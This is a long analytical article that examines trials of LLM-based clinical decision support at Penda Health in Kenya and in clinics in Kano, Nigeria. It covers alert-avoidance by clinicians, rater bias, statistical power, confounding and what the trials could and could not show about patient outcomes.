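Its main measure was the left-in-red rate, the share of visits in which the last check at one or more stages was still red. In the diarrhoea case, the clinician removed the antibiotic and the software checked the new plan. The visit would no longer count as left in red if that check and the last checks at the other stages were yellow or green. If a clinician in the comparison group had written the same prescription, the software would have logged the same red result without showing it to the clinician, and the visit would probably have stayed red.

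The comparison matters because some red results disappear even when clinicians never see them. In the comparison group, 45–50% of visits had a red result at the first check of at least one stage, but only about 40% ended in red. Clinicians may have added the missing details later in the visit as part of their normal work. If Penda had looked only at clinicians who received alerts, it could have credited the software with such corrections too.

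In the first month, Penda interrupted clinicians' work with thousands of warnings, but this changed little. Both groups left about 35–40% of visits in red, and the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts.

A high left-in-red rate has several possible causes, which need different remedies. If clinicians don't see the alerts, the developers must fix the display or the delays. If clinicians dismiss the alerts unread, training may help. If they read the alerts and disagree, the prompt may be wrong. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found most of them sound, so it concentrated on persuading clinicians to use them.

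### Coaching, champions and rankings

From March 1, Penda actively promoted the tool. It appointed a respected clinician at each site as a peer champion, who showed colleagues how to use the tool and gave them weekly feedback. In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved the patient's care. Managers coached individuals who seldom acted on alerts.

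Penda also told each clinician with the tool their own left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers it placed them in. Many were surprised by their position. The rate for clinicians with the tool then fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%.

The improvement was uneven. At the start, the clinician at the 10th percentile, who did better than nine in ten colleagues, left 20% of visits in red. By the end, the clinician at that percentile left none. Among clinicians with the highest rates of visits left in red, some of the early improvement had disappeared by the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally disengaged. Coaching aimed at the average clinician may do little for them.

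A rate of zero is not necessarily ideal either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of the same tool, in which experts assessed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They considered about 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician who rightly rejects advice from that 4% leaves the visit in red, and the ranking counts this as a failure. Penda could correct for this by letting clinicians record why they rejected an alert and excluding cases where a reviewer agrees with them.

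### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. At first, Penda used the left-in-red rate only to check whether clinicians were responding to alerts. Once Penda ranked clinicians by the rate, they had a reason to lower it in any way they could, not just by responding to alerts.

The model receives only what the clinician types, so a clinician can clear an alert in several ways. Suppose a four-year-old has a high fever and a severe headache, and the notes don't mention the neck. The model returns a red alert because a stiff neck can be a sign of meningitis. One clinician may then examine the child and write "neck soft". Another may have already examined the child and only now record the finding. A third may type the same words without examining the child. All three alerts turn green, but only the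 first child receives better care, and the third is worse off because the record now falsely rules out a warning sign.

There is no direct evidence that Penda's clinicians invented findings, but their notes did become longer. The median rose from about 500 characters to 600 for clinicians with the tool, and from about 400 to 490 for those without it. The longer notes could reflect more thorough examinations, better recording of the same examinations, or padding. Notes in the comparison group may have grown because colleagues copied one another. One clinician described a "ripple effect" on those without the tool.

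The colours matched the quality of care in most categories. Independent physicians rated a sample of visits and found treatment errors in 68% of those with a red final treatment check, 54% of those with yellow and 34% of those with green. Diagnosis and history showed the same pattern. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so clearing a red alert about tests did not indicate better testing. And because a third of the green treatment plans still contained an error, a falling left-in-red rate could not show that most care was sound.

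Korom and colleagues themselves raise Goodhart's law when discussing another result. Language models' ratings of the notes generally showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than physicians' ratings did. For errors in history-taking, GPT-4.1's ratings showed a reduction of 47%, compared with 32% in physicians' ratings. Clinicians had spent weeks revising notes in response to one OpenAI model, and a related model may rate notes higher for features that clinicians learned to include from the first. A clinic that uses a language model to give advice should therefore be wary of using a similar one to judge whether the advice worked.

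Penda may soon give clinicians stronger reasons to write notes that avoid alerts. Sarah Kiptinness, its head of medical services, told Park that Penda wanted to use the alerts for individual feedback, such as telling a clinician that they manage pregnancies well but need to improve with children. This could make training much more useful. Clinicians would have even more reason to write notes this way if the same figures ever affected pay or promotion.

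### Better care or better notes

Over the study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. Looser prompts cannot easily explain the fall, because they would have reduced red alerts in both groups if both ran the same version. Clinicians with the tool had changed what they did or wrote before the first alert appeared.

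Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. In their view, a clinician who has removed an unnecessary antibiotic after several red alerts stops prescribing it. Several users called the tool educational, and one said it made them more thoughtful about unnecessary prescriptions. Clinicians may instead have learned which phrases prevent alerts and begun including them from the start, while treating patients much as before. Both may have happened, even in the same person.

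Initial red alerts also fell when the researchers counted only the early, history-related checks. Later checks might start red less often because an alert about the history led to a better diagnosis and treatment in the same visit, even if the clinician learned nothing lasting. Earlier advice could hardly have influenced the history-related checks, so the fall there is good evidence of a lasting change in habits. However, the history is also where extra typing clears an alert most easily.

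Initial red alerts about treatment fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, which is harder to achieve by changing the notes alone. To avoid an alert about metronidazole, the clinician normally has to leave it off the prescription, and then the pharmacy doesn't dispense it. But a fuller note could also make the same prescription look justified. The physicians who rated the visits had the same limitation as the model because they also worked from the record.

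Penda has its own pharmacies and laboratories, whose records don't depend on how clinicians describe a visit. It could use them to count how many children with diarrhoea received an antibiotic in each group, or how many patients with a fever had a malaria test. If prescribing and testing changed along with the alerts, real learning would be the better explanation. Penda would still have to check that clinicians were not changing the diagnosis to suit the prescription.

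To test history-taking and some examinations, trained actors could visit clinicians in both groups with the same rehearsed symptoms and record what each clinician asked and examined. Comparing these records with the clinicians' notes would show whether the extra text described extra work. Actors can't imitate a feverish four-year-old, so an observer would have to sit in on children's visits, but clinicians tend to be more careful when someone is watching.

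Penda could also use its existing data to test whether clinicians were mainly writing to avoid alerts. If they were, physicians would find more errors in the green visits of clinicians who could see the colours than in those of the comparison group, whose clinicians could not see them. The published error rates by colour combine the two groups, but Penda could separate them.

### What the software did and what the coaching did

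Only clinicians with the tool received the coaching and rankings, so the difference between the groups measures the combined effect of all three. The timing suggests that the coaching mattered, since the groups' left-in-red rates clearly diverged only after the first month. The reduction in treatment errors was also larger in the later period, at 13% compared with 4%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

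But the first month is a poor guide to what the software can do alone. Replies were slow, some red alerts did not appear reliably, and Penda was still revising the prompts. Clinicians were also new to the tool and might have responded to more alerts by March without coaching. Some of the later improvement is therefore due to the repairs and to practice.

The coaching might have worked without the alerts on clinicians' screens. Penda could have used the shadow-mode results to tell clinicians in the comparison group which mistakes they made most often, and given them the same champions and rankings. To separate the effects of the tool and the coaching, it would have needed four groups: one with only the tool, one with only coaching based on those results, one with both and one with neither.

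The later trial is closer to a test of the tool alone because Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use it, though many of its clinicians had presumably received Penda's coaching that spring. The trial found better notes but no significant difference in treatment failure. A clinic elsewhere that installs the same software without champions, weekly feedback or someone to review the alerts would be trying something that neither study tested.

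## AI Consult in a randomised trial

Two studies in 2025 compared Penda clinicians who had the redesigned AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Korom and colleagues ran the first, a quality improvement study that accompanied the rollout and ended on April 18. Four days later, Agweyu and colleagues began enrolling patients in a cluster-randomised trial of almost the same tool. Both teams assigned clinicians randomly, so the studies differ mainly in what they measured.

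| | Quality improvement study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2025 | January 30 to April 18 | April 22 to July 16 |
| Clinicians | 57 with the tool, 49 without | 52 with the tool, 51 without |
| Size | 39,849 visits at 15 clinics | 9,691 patients at 16 clinics |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 |
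| Patients followed up | 38.5% | 99% |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The first study's headline figure is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the notes from 5,666 randomly sampled visits. The physicians did not know that the study was about an AI tool or which clinicians had it. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover March 1 to April 18, when Penda was also coaching clinicians to use the tool.

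The published reductions imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. For diagnostic errors, the figures were about 35% and 29%. Adjusting for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients barely changed either result.

The physicians often disagreed with each other. Two of them independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement on whether there was an error, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. At 0.22, two physicians would agree about 61% of the time on whether a treatment plan contained an error, when chance alone would produce about 50% agreement.

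Random disagreement of this kind is unlikely to have created the difference between the groups. The physicians didn't know who had the tool, so their inconsistency would have affected both groups and made a real difference look smaller. A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, so some of the reduction could reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Korom and colleagues treated this result as exploratory because more than 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

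Patients' behaviour after a visit can also be a misleading sign of its quality. Patients were less likely to seek care outside Penda if they received medicines that the physicians considered inappropriate (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones). Some patients may expect an antibiotic for a cold and look for one elsewhere if the clinician rightly refuses. If so, a tool that prevents needless prescriptions could appear to make care worse.

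OpenAI funded the study, helped to analyse it, selected the physicians and employed seven of the 18 authors. Blinding protected the ratings from bias towards the tool, but not the decisions about how to analyse the results or which ones to emphasise.

### More failures, but lower adjusted odds

The trial was more independent. PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it, and OpenAI had no role in its design, analysis or publication, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to help develop the tool. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda. When PATH (2025) announced the trial, it hoped to learn whether the tool could reduce missed diagnoses and repeat visits.

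A treatment failure could be a return to primary care with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two members of a panel of six family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

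Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one, and the odds ratio is the tool group's odds divided by the control group's. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08. Because failures were rare, this means about 8% more failures with the tool. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, or roughly 23% fewer failures.

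The reversal probably arose because the two groups' patients came from a different mix of clinics. At Kawangware, 329 of 353 patients (93%) saw a clinical officer who had the tool, but at Pipeline only 90 of 675 (13%) did. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic in the trial, the share was 73%. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients saw an officer with the tool, differences between clinics would make the tool look worse in the raw comparison.

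An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 25 of 500 (5.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 44 of 1,500 (2.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the totals make it look harmful because two-thirds of the patients in the tool group attended Clinic A, where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

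Agweyu and colleagues' main analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, so one officer with many patients and many failures has less influence on the result. This makes the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 a better estimate than the unadjusted 1.08. But for the adjustment to make that much difference, failure rates must have varied considerably between clinics or officers, so the result depends on how well the statistical model accounted for that variation. Korom and colleagues' study was less exposed to this problem because Penda had divided the clinicians within each clinic.

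Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the effect at each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, especially if the clinic had few failures.

Press coverage of the trial used different figures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Both said the difference was not statistically significant, but someone who read only one could easily misjudge which group had more failures.

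### How many patients a trial needs

A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Agweyu and colleagues aimed to enrol 9,000 patients, which they calculated would give the trial 80% power to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%.

A standard approximation for the number of patients needed is:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

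Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and 7.85 is the constant for 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting half the difference takes roughly four times as many patients.

The researchers also multiplied the number by 1.5, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and so provide less information than unrelated patients. They allowed for losing 10% of patients before the end of follow-up. With the same allowances, the formula gives these approximate totals for both groups together:

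| Change to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.0% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.74% | 142,000 |
| Hospital admission or death falls from 0.4% to 0.3% | 183,000 |

The second row is close to the trial's estimated effect of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If the true odds ratio was 0.77, a trial with this much uncertainty would have produced a significant result only about one time in three.

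In their discussion, Agweyu and colleagues partly attribute the uncertainty to a lower failure rate than they had anticipated. But the control group's rate of 2.0% matches the 2% they had assumed when planning the trial. The larger problem was that they had planned for a halving of failures, and the tool's true effect is probably smaller.

Two academics whom PATH commissioned estimated that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as hospital admission and death, would require more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and a senior author of the trial, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000. The team decided not to extend the trial.

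Penda has enough patients for a much larger study, since its clinics recorded almost 88,000 visits during the 11 weeks of the rollout. The difficulty is obtaining consent and phoning everyone twice. Penda could instead keep assigning the tool at random and count unplanned return visits, which it already records. In the quality improvement study, these followed 6.0% of visits with the tool and 6.2% of those without it. Such a study would be much cheaper, but it would miss patients who went elsewhere, and patients can also return because a clinician rightly withheld a medicine they wanted.

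### What the trial could not rule out

The trial's abstract concludes that the tool "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days." Both claims are stronger than the data justify.

The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase (odds ratio 0.55 to 1.08). In absolute terms, the researchers estimated a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial therefore makes a halving of failures unlikely, but it cannot distinguish a useful reduction from no effect.

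Even a modest reduction in failures could be worthwhile because the model costs so little to run. Its fees averaged four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. If the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, each would cost $8 in model fees to prevent.

The evidence on serious harm is more limited. Fourteen of the analysed patients in the tool group were admitted to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with the tool nearly doubling the odds of these events.

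The panel reviewed each serious event and attributed none to the tool. A panel can identify clear mistakes this way, such as a dangerous dose recommended by the model. It is less likely to notice harm that looks like the normal course of an illness, for example when a clinician does not look for a second diagnosis because a green tick was reassuring.

To show that a tool is safe enough, researchers usually run a non-inferiority test, in which they specify in advance the largest increase in harm they would accept and enrol enough patients to rule out anything larger. Agweyu and colleagues had not planned one, and they warn readers not to treat the lack of a difference as evidence that the groups were equally safe. An increase of one admission or death per 1,000 visits would be far too small for the trial to detect, but across Penda's 400,000 annual visits it would mean 400 more admissions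 or deaths a year. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care or referral, so it provides little evidence about their safety.

Korom and colleagues' study has similar limits. Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports during it, seven for the tool group and five for the control group. None described advice that had created a new risk, but in three of the tool group's reports the model had failed to suggest a safer alternative. One of these involved a medicine unsafe in early pregnancy, and in another the clinician had missed a positive test for a stomach infection.

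In three of the control group's reports, the model in shadow mode had raised red alerts that might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. These cases suggest that the tool could prevent serious harm, but they can't show how often, because staff reported only a few of the visits in which something went wrong.

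### Better-rated plans but similar prescriptions

Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes in the trial, as in the earlier study. The panel rated 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater in the tool group for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. The trial's evidence is stronger because the funder did not sell the model, the raters all practised in Kenya, and Penda added no incentives to follow the alerts.

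Agweyu and colleagues also looked at tests and prescriptions, which depend less on how fully a clinician writes notes. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% in the tool group and 79% in the control group received antibiotics. Of those who received malaria medicine, 26 of 30 in the tool group had a malaria test, compared with 23 of 29 in the control group. Clinicians diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed in the tool group and 5.5% in the control group. Chance could explain all these differences.

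The comparisons of malaria and fever treatment involved too few patients to detect anything but a large change. They give no clear evidence that the tool changed patients' care as well as the writing, but they don't rule it out.

Only one of nine comparisons of this kind was statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool classified 50% of patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% for clinicians without it. The researchers suggest that the model had identified some of these patients as already having diabetes. The difference could also be due to chance. If the tool had no effect on any of the nine measures, and the measures were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant difference.

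After adjustment, the tool group also spent an average of 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics than the control group, which averaged $3.85. Antibiotic use in patients with fever was similar in the two groups, so clinicians with the tool may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. The saving was larger than the four-cent model fee, but that fee doesn't include the cost of building and maintaining the system. The researchers had not planned this analysis and looked at several types of medicine, so another study should confirm the saving before a clinic budgets for it.

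One reason for the small changes in care may be that clinicians often followed good advice only in part. Of the 1,000 red alerts the panel reviewed, 918 contained sound advice. Clinicians fully followed 180 of these (20%), partly followed 532 (58%) and ignored 206 (22%). Even among the 494 alerts with the highest rating, they fully followed 130 and ignored 130.

The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians had ignored the advice completely in only 232, so the panel must have objected to many cases where they followed part of it. For example, a clinician might add a recommended test but keep an unnecessary antibiotic.

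Clinicians also did not seem much more likely to reject poor advice than sound advice. They at least partly followed 56 of the 82 alerts that the panel considered neutral or unsafe (68%), compared with 78% of the sound ones. With only 82 neutral or unsafe alerts, the difference could be due to chance. Penda should therefore be careful about simply urging clinicians to follow more alerts, because they might also follow more of the bad ones.

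### Why better plans may not have reduced failures

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing what a trial measures. Some outcomes are easier to attribute to the model, while others, such as deaths, matter more to patients but have many other causes. AI Consult's two studies measured different kinds of outcome, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

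Most patients in primary care recover even if their treatment is imperfect. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, told the University of Birmingham that many conditions resolve with little treatment, so better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. Figures from the two studies support this. In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, but in the second, treatment failed for only 2% of the control group.

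Suppose every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the tool reduced failures by 13%, as it did treatment errors. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%, or by 2.6 failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 142,000 patients to detect that difference reliably. So this trial could easily have missed the benefit even if the earlier study's estimate was accurate. The true benefit might be smaller, since some failures have causes no clinician could have prevented.

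Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's care was already good, which left less room for improvement. Penda audits its clinicians' work and gives them regular feedback, which could help explain the low failure rate. But treatment errors were common, so there was probably still plenty to correct. Clinics with weaker care might have more failures to prevent, but they might also lack the laboratory tests and medicines that clinicians need to follow AI Consult's advice.

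The trial could have understated the tool's benefit because officers in both groups worked at the same clinics and could discuss cases, and because a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool. The researchers recorded only 45 violations of this kind, too few to matter much.

The earlier rollout could matter more because, unless the researchers kept the same groups, about half of the control officers had probably been using AI Consult until a few days before the trial. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid triggering red alerts. If those habits persisted, the trial compared officers who had the tool with others who had recently learned from it. But the notes still differed clearly between the groups, so earlier use did not remove all of the tool's effect.

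The follow-up was also short, at 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert drew attention to his fast heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart and heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the boy might have recovered from the cold within 14 days, and a trial like this one would have recorded no treatment failure despite the missed defect.

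A longer trial would be more likely to capture such benefits. But it would probably not have shown much benefit for high blood pressure, because clinicians with the tool did not diagnose more cases or start treatment more often. Better long-term control would require more diagnoses, more patients starting treatment, or better care for patients already diagnosed.

The most convincing explanation is that any effect was small and failures were rare, because this follows from the two studies' figures. Contact between the groups and the short follow-up may also have made the effect harder to detect, but the trial cannot show by how much.

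### A result for one version of the model

The trial tested GPT-4o with a particular set of instructions. Agweyu and colleagues identify the model as the May 2025 release, but they began enrolling patients in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong. Another clinic cannot reproduce the test without knowing which version the clinicians used.

The researchers published their results in June 2026, almost a year after the last patient enrolled. They describe the results as a benchmark for that time, since newer models are likely to reason better. Penda designed the software to make the model easy to replace, and a clinic installing the tool now would have little reason to choose GPT-4o.

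A newer model could help most by catching the errors that GPT-4o missed in treatment plans it marked green. Improving the advice in red alerts would help less, because most of it was already sound and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the sound advice. They would not necessarily follow more if the model were better.

A new model could also make the tool less useful. If it detected twice as many genuine problems and marked them all red, the interruptions could cause alert fatigue. Penda would need to check the number and speed of the alerts as well as their accuracy.

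After a blind comparison of the old and new versions on records of past visits, Penda could give the new version to a random half of clinicians and compare the two groups on how often they follow the tool's advice and what they prescribe. This would take far fewer patients than a trial that measures treatment failures.

Such a comparison would not show whether patients recover more often, and repeating a trial of 100,000 patients for every new model would be impractical. Penda could combine results from several versions to get enough patients, but the average might hide a version that performed worse than the others. Reporting each version separately would avoid this, but each would then have too few patients to detect a modest change.

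## Decision support in Kano, judged by doctors who saw the same patients

The physicians who rated care at Penda had only the notes, so they could not fully tell better care from better writing. In Kano, a city in northern Nigeria, the physicians who rated health workers' care plans had examined and treated the same patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports that health workers rewrote many of their plans after reading a language model's comments, but that these physicians saw little or no improvement.

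### Two plans for each patient

The study ran from January 30 to May 26, 2025, in two private clinics. Each patient first saw one of 21 community health extension workers, who train for three years, mainly in outreach, basic care, maternal health and referral. The health worker took a history, examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. Some prescriptions depended on a test result; a malaria medicine, for example, might be given only if the test was positive.

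The EHR then sent the note to a language model with instructions to comment as a supervising physician would and give two or three short pieces of advice. The prompt listed the tests the clinic could do and ruled out scans. The trial's registry entry, Abaluck and colleagues' *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2026), identifies the model as the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini. After reading the comments, the health worker could revise the plan. The original is the unassisted plan, and the version after the comments is the assisted plan.

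Neither plan affected the patient's care, because a physician carried out a separate consultation, ordered any tests and provided the treatment. Research staff then offered extra tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms. That evening or the next day, the physician looked at all the results and rated the health worker's two plans, labelled A and B, without knowing which was which.

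Because every patient has both plans, differences between patients cannot distort the comparison. This makes a few hundred patients far more informative than they would be in a trial with separate groups. But the health workers also got a second look at their work, and some might have improved their plans without any comments. The study cannot separate the effect of the comments from the effect of the second look.

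Because of a software error, the plan physicians read first was always the unassisted one during the first month. Physicians were about 7 percentage points less likely to call the first plan they read the less harmful of the two, so reading order alone would have made the assisted plans look better in that month's ratings. The researchers therefore used ratings only from the 491 patients seen from February 25, of whom 450 appear in the results. They used all 660 patients for comparisons that did not depend on physicians' opinions.

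### Four yardsticks

After reading the comments, health workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. Abaluck and colleagues judged these changes by the on-site physicians' ratings, how closely the plans matched the physicians' own, laboratory results, and the ratings of academic physicians who read the notes of 59 patients. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

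| Yardstick | Measure | Unassisted plans | Change in assisted plans, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians' ratings | Any treatment error | 64.2% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| | Risk of lasting harm | 8.6% | −0.9 (−1.9 to 0.1) |
| | Needed medicine missing | 38.3% | −2.5 (−4.9 to −0.1) |
| Match with the physician's plan | Includes a medicine the physician did not prescribe | 81.2% | −1.1 (−3.1 to 0.9) |
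| | Lacks a medicine the physician prescribed | 65.6% | −1.4 (−3.0 to 0.2) |
| | Lacks a diagnosis the physician made | 73.0% | −0.2 (−1.6 to 1.2) |
| Laboratory results | Malaria test ordered, patient negative | 52.2% | −3.8 (−6.3 to −1.3) |
| | Urine test ordered, patient negative | 7.1% | +3.7 (1.3 to 6.1) |
| | Anaemia test ordered, patient negative | 8.2% | +5.1 (2.7 to 7.5) |
| | Wrong treatment for one of the three conditions | 7.4% | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.4) |
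| Academic reviewers' ratings | Any treatment error | 63.4% | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) |
| | Risk of lasting harm | 20.1% | −8.4 (−13.5 to −3.3) |

The on-site physicians' ratings rule out a large improvement. The physicians found errors in almost two-thirds of the unassisted plans, so there was plenty to correct, but the interval excludes a fall in that share of more than about four percentage points. At Penda, physicians reading notes found a 13% relative reduction in treatment errors, which here would have been a fall of about eight points.

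The physicians considered the two plans equally harmful for 51% of patients, and their preferences for the rest were split almost evenly. Assisted plans omitted a needed medicine or care instruction less often, but they included more tests that the physicians considered unhelpful (10.2 per 100 patients, compared with 8.0 for unassisted plans).

Physicians rated harm on a scale of healthy time lost, marked with examples of errors. An unnecessary antibiotic for a child was marked as a loss of five hours, untreated malaria in a child as 11 weeks, and the wrong antibiotics for a child in septic shock as 28 years. By these ratings, patients would have lost an average of 42 days under the unassisted plans and six fewer under the assisted plans. The interval for that difference runs from 35 fewer days to 23 more, because a few ratings of many years dominate the average.

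Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) anticipated this problem in the analysis plan they filed before the study, so they chose four simpler main measures: any treatment error, a very harmful error, which plan was better, and wrong treatment for the three tested conditions. None improved significantly at the 5% level. The share of very harmful plans came closest, falling by 0.9 percentage points according to the paper's results table and 1.1 according to its text. The researchers suggest that the model's benefit lies in preventing a few serious mistakes, but a larger study would have to confirm this.

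### What the laboratory tests found

The laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan, and they show that the comments changed which tests health workers ordered without finding more disease. Among patients with a known result, the assisted plans included 22 fewer malaria tests for patients without malaria. But they added 13 urine tests and 23 anaemia tests for patients who did not have those conditions. (A patient with no relevant symptoms counted as not having the condition.)

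The prompt probably caused part of this shift. It told the model to recommend a malaria test only if nothing else explained the fever, and it listed the symptoms that should lead to an anaemia test.

| Condition | Patients who tested positive | Tested in the unassisted plan | Tested in the assisted plan | Tested in the physician's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
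| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The comments led to 24 more anaemia tests with a known result, and one was positive. About 11% of all the adults checked had anaemia, so testing 24 of them at random would have found two or three cases. Chance could explain the shortfall, but nothing here suggests that the model picked out the patients more likely to have anaemia. The extra tests may still be worthwhile. A urine test, for example, costs 50 cents, so finding one infection with 15 extra tests cost $7.50.

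In the one malaria case where the assisted plan was judged worse, the model had advised the health worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment. This advice was sound, but the health worker made the plan worse by removing the test and keeping the medicine.

The table also shows that the physicians were an imperfect standard. They ordered a test for only four of the 49 patients with anaemia, and they missed more malaria than the health workers did. A health worker's plan therefore did not always get worse when it moved away from the physician's.

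### Why a plan can read better without being better

A model that comments on a note can use only what the note contains. Suppose a man tells a health worker that he has a cough, and the health worker doesn't ask how long he has had it. The model advises against an antibiotic and suggests adding warning signs to watch for, and the health worker revises the plan. A reviewer who reads only the two plans will prefer the revised one. But a physician who sees the same man asks more questions and learns that he has been coughing for two months and losing weight, which may mean tuberculosis. The physician concludes that both plans miss the main problem.

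Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this kind of gap mattered. They gave the model the physician's record of the symptoms and examination, together with the health worker's diagnosis and plan, and had it comment again. Its advice on tests improved. For every 100 patients, it made about ten more recommendations that would bring the tests closer to the physician's choice, and seven fewer that would move them further away. Its advice on prescriptions hardly changed. Even with the physician's information, the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Missing information therefore explains only part of the poor result, though the physicians' records may have been incomplete too.

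It also does not fully explain why the academic reviewers were more positive than the on-site physicians. The reviewers worked at a university and a teaching hospital in Kano and had four years of postgraduate training. They had the physician's note and all the test results as well as the health worker's plans, so they would have seen the two-month cough. They would have missed only what the physician left out of the note, such as how ill the patient looked or whether they were likely to take a medicine every day.

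The two groups also disagreed less than the headline result suggests. The researchers had chosen the 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the plans. For these patients, the academic reviewers found that the assisted plans reduced the risk of lasting harm by 8.4 points, and the on-site physicians found 6.5. The physicians' estimate is much less certain, ranging from a 14.3-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase.

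The academic reviewers and the on-site physicians disagreed most clearly about which plan was better overall. The academic reviewers chose the assisted plan as the less harmful one more often than the unassisted plan, by 25 percentage points. The on-site physicians leaned towards the unassisted plan by 7 points, with an interval from 30 points in its favour to 16 points against it.

Ratings made from notes do not always favour the assisted plan. When the researchers had GPT-5 rate harm for the 450 patients, it found short-term harm in 96% of unassisted plans, compared with the physicians' 52%, but no significant improvement in the assisted plans. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial at Penda, by contrast, reviewers preferred the assisted notes, although treatment failure did not differ significantly.

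A manual review pointed to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure as a more specific cause in Kano. The model's comments led health workers to do more for these patients, and the academic reviewers gave more credit for this extra care than the on-site physicians did.

### One patient with high blood pressure

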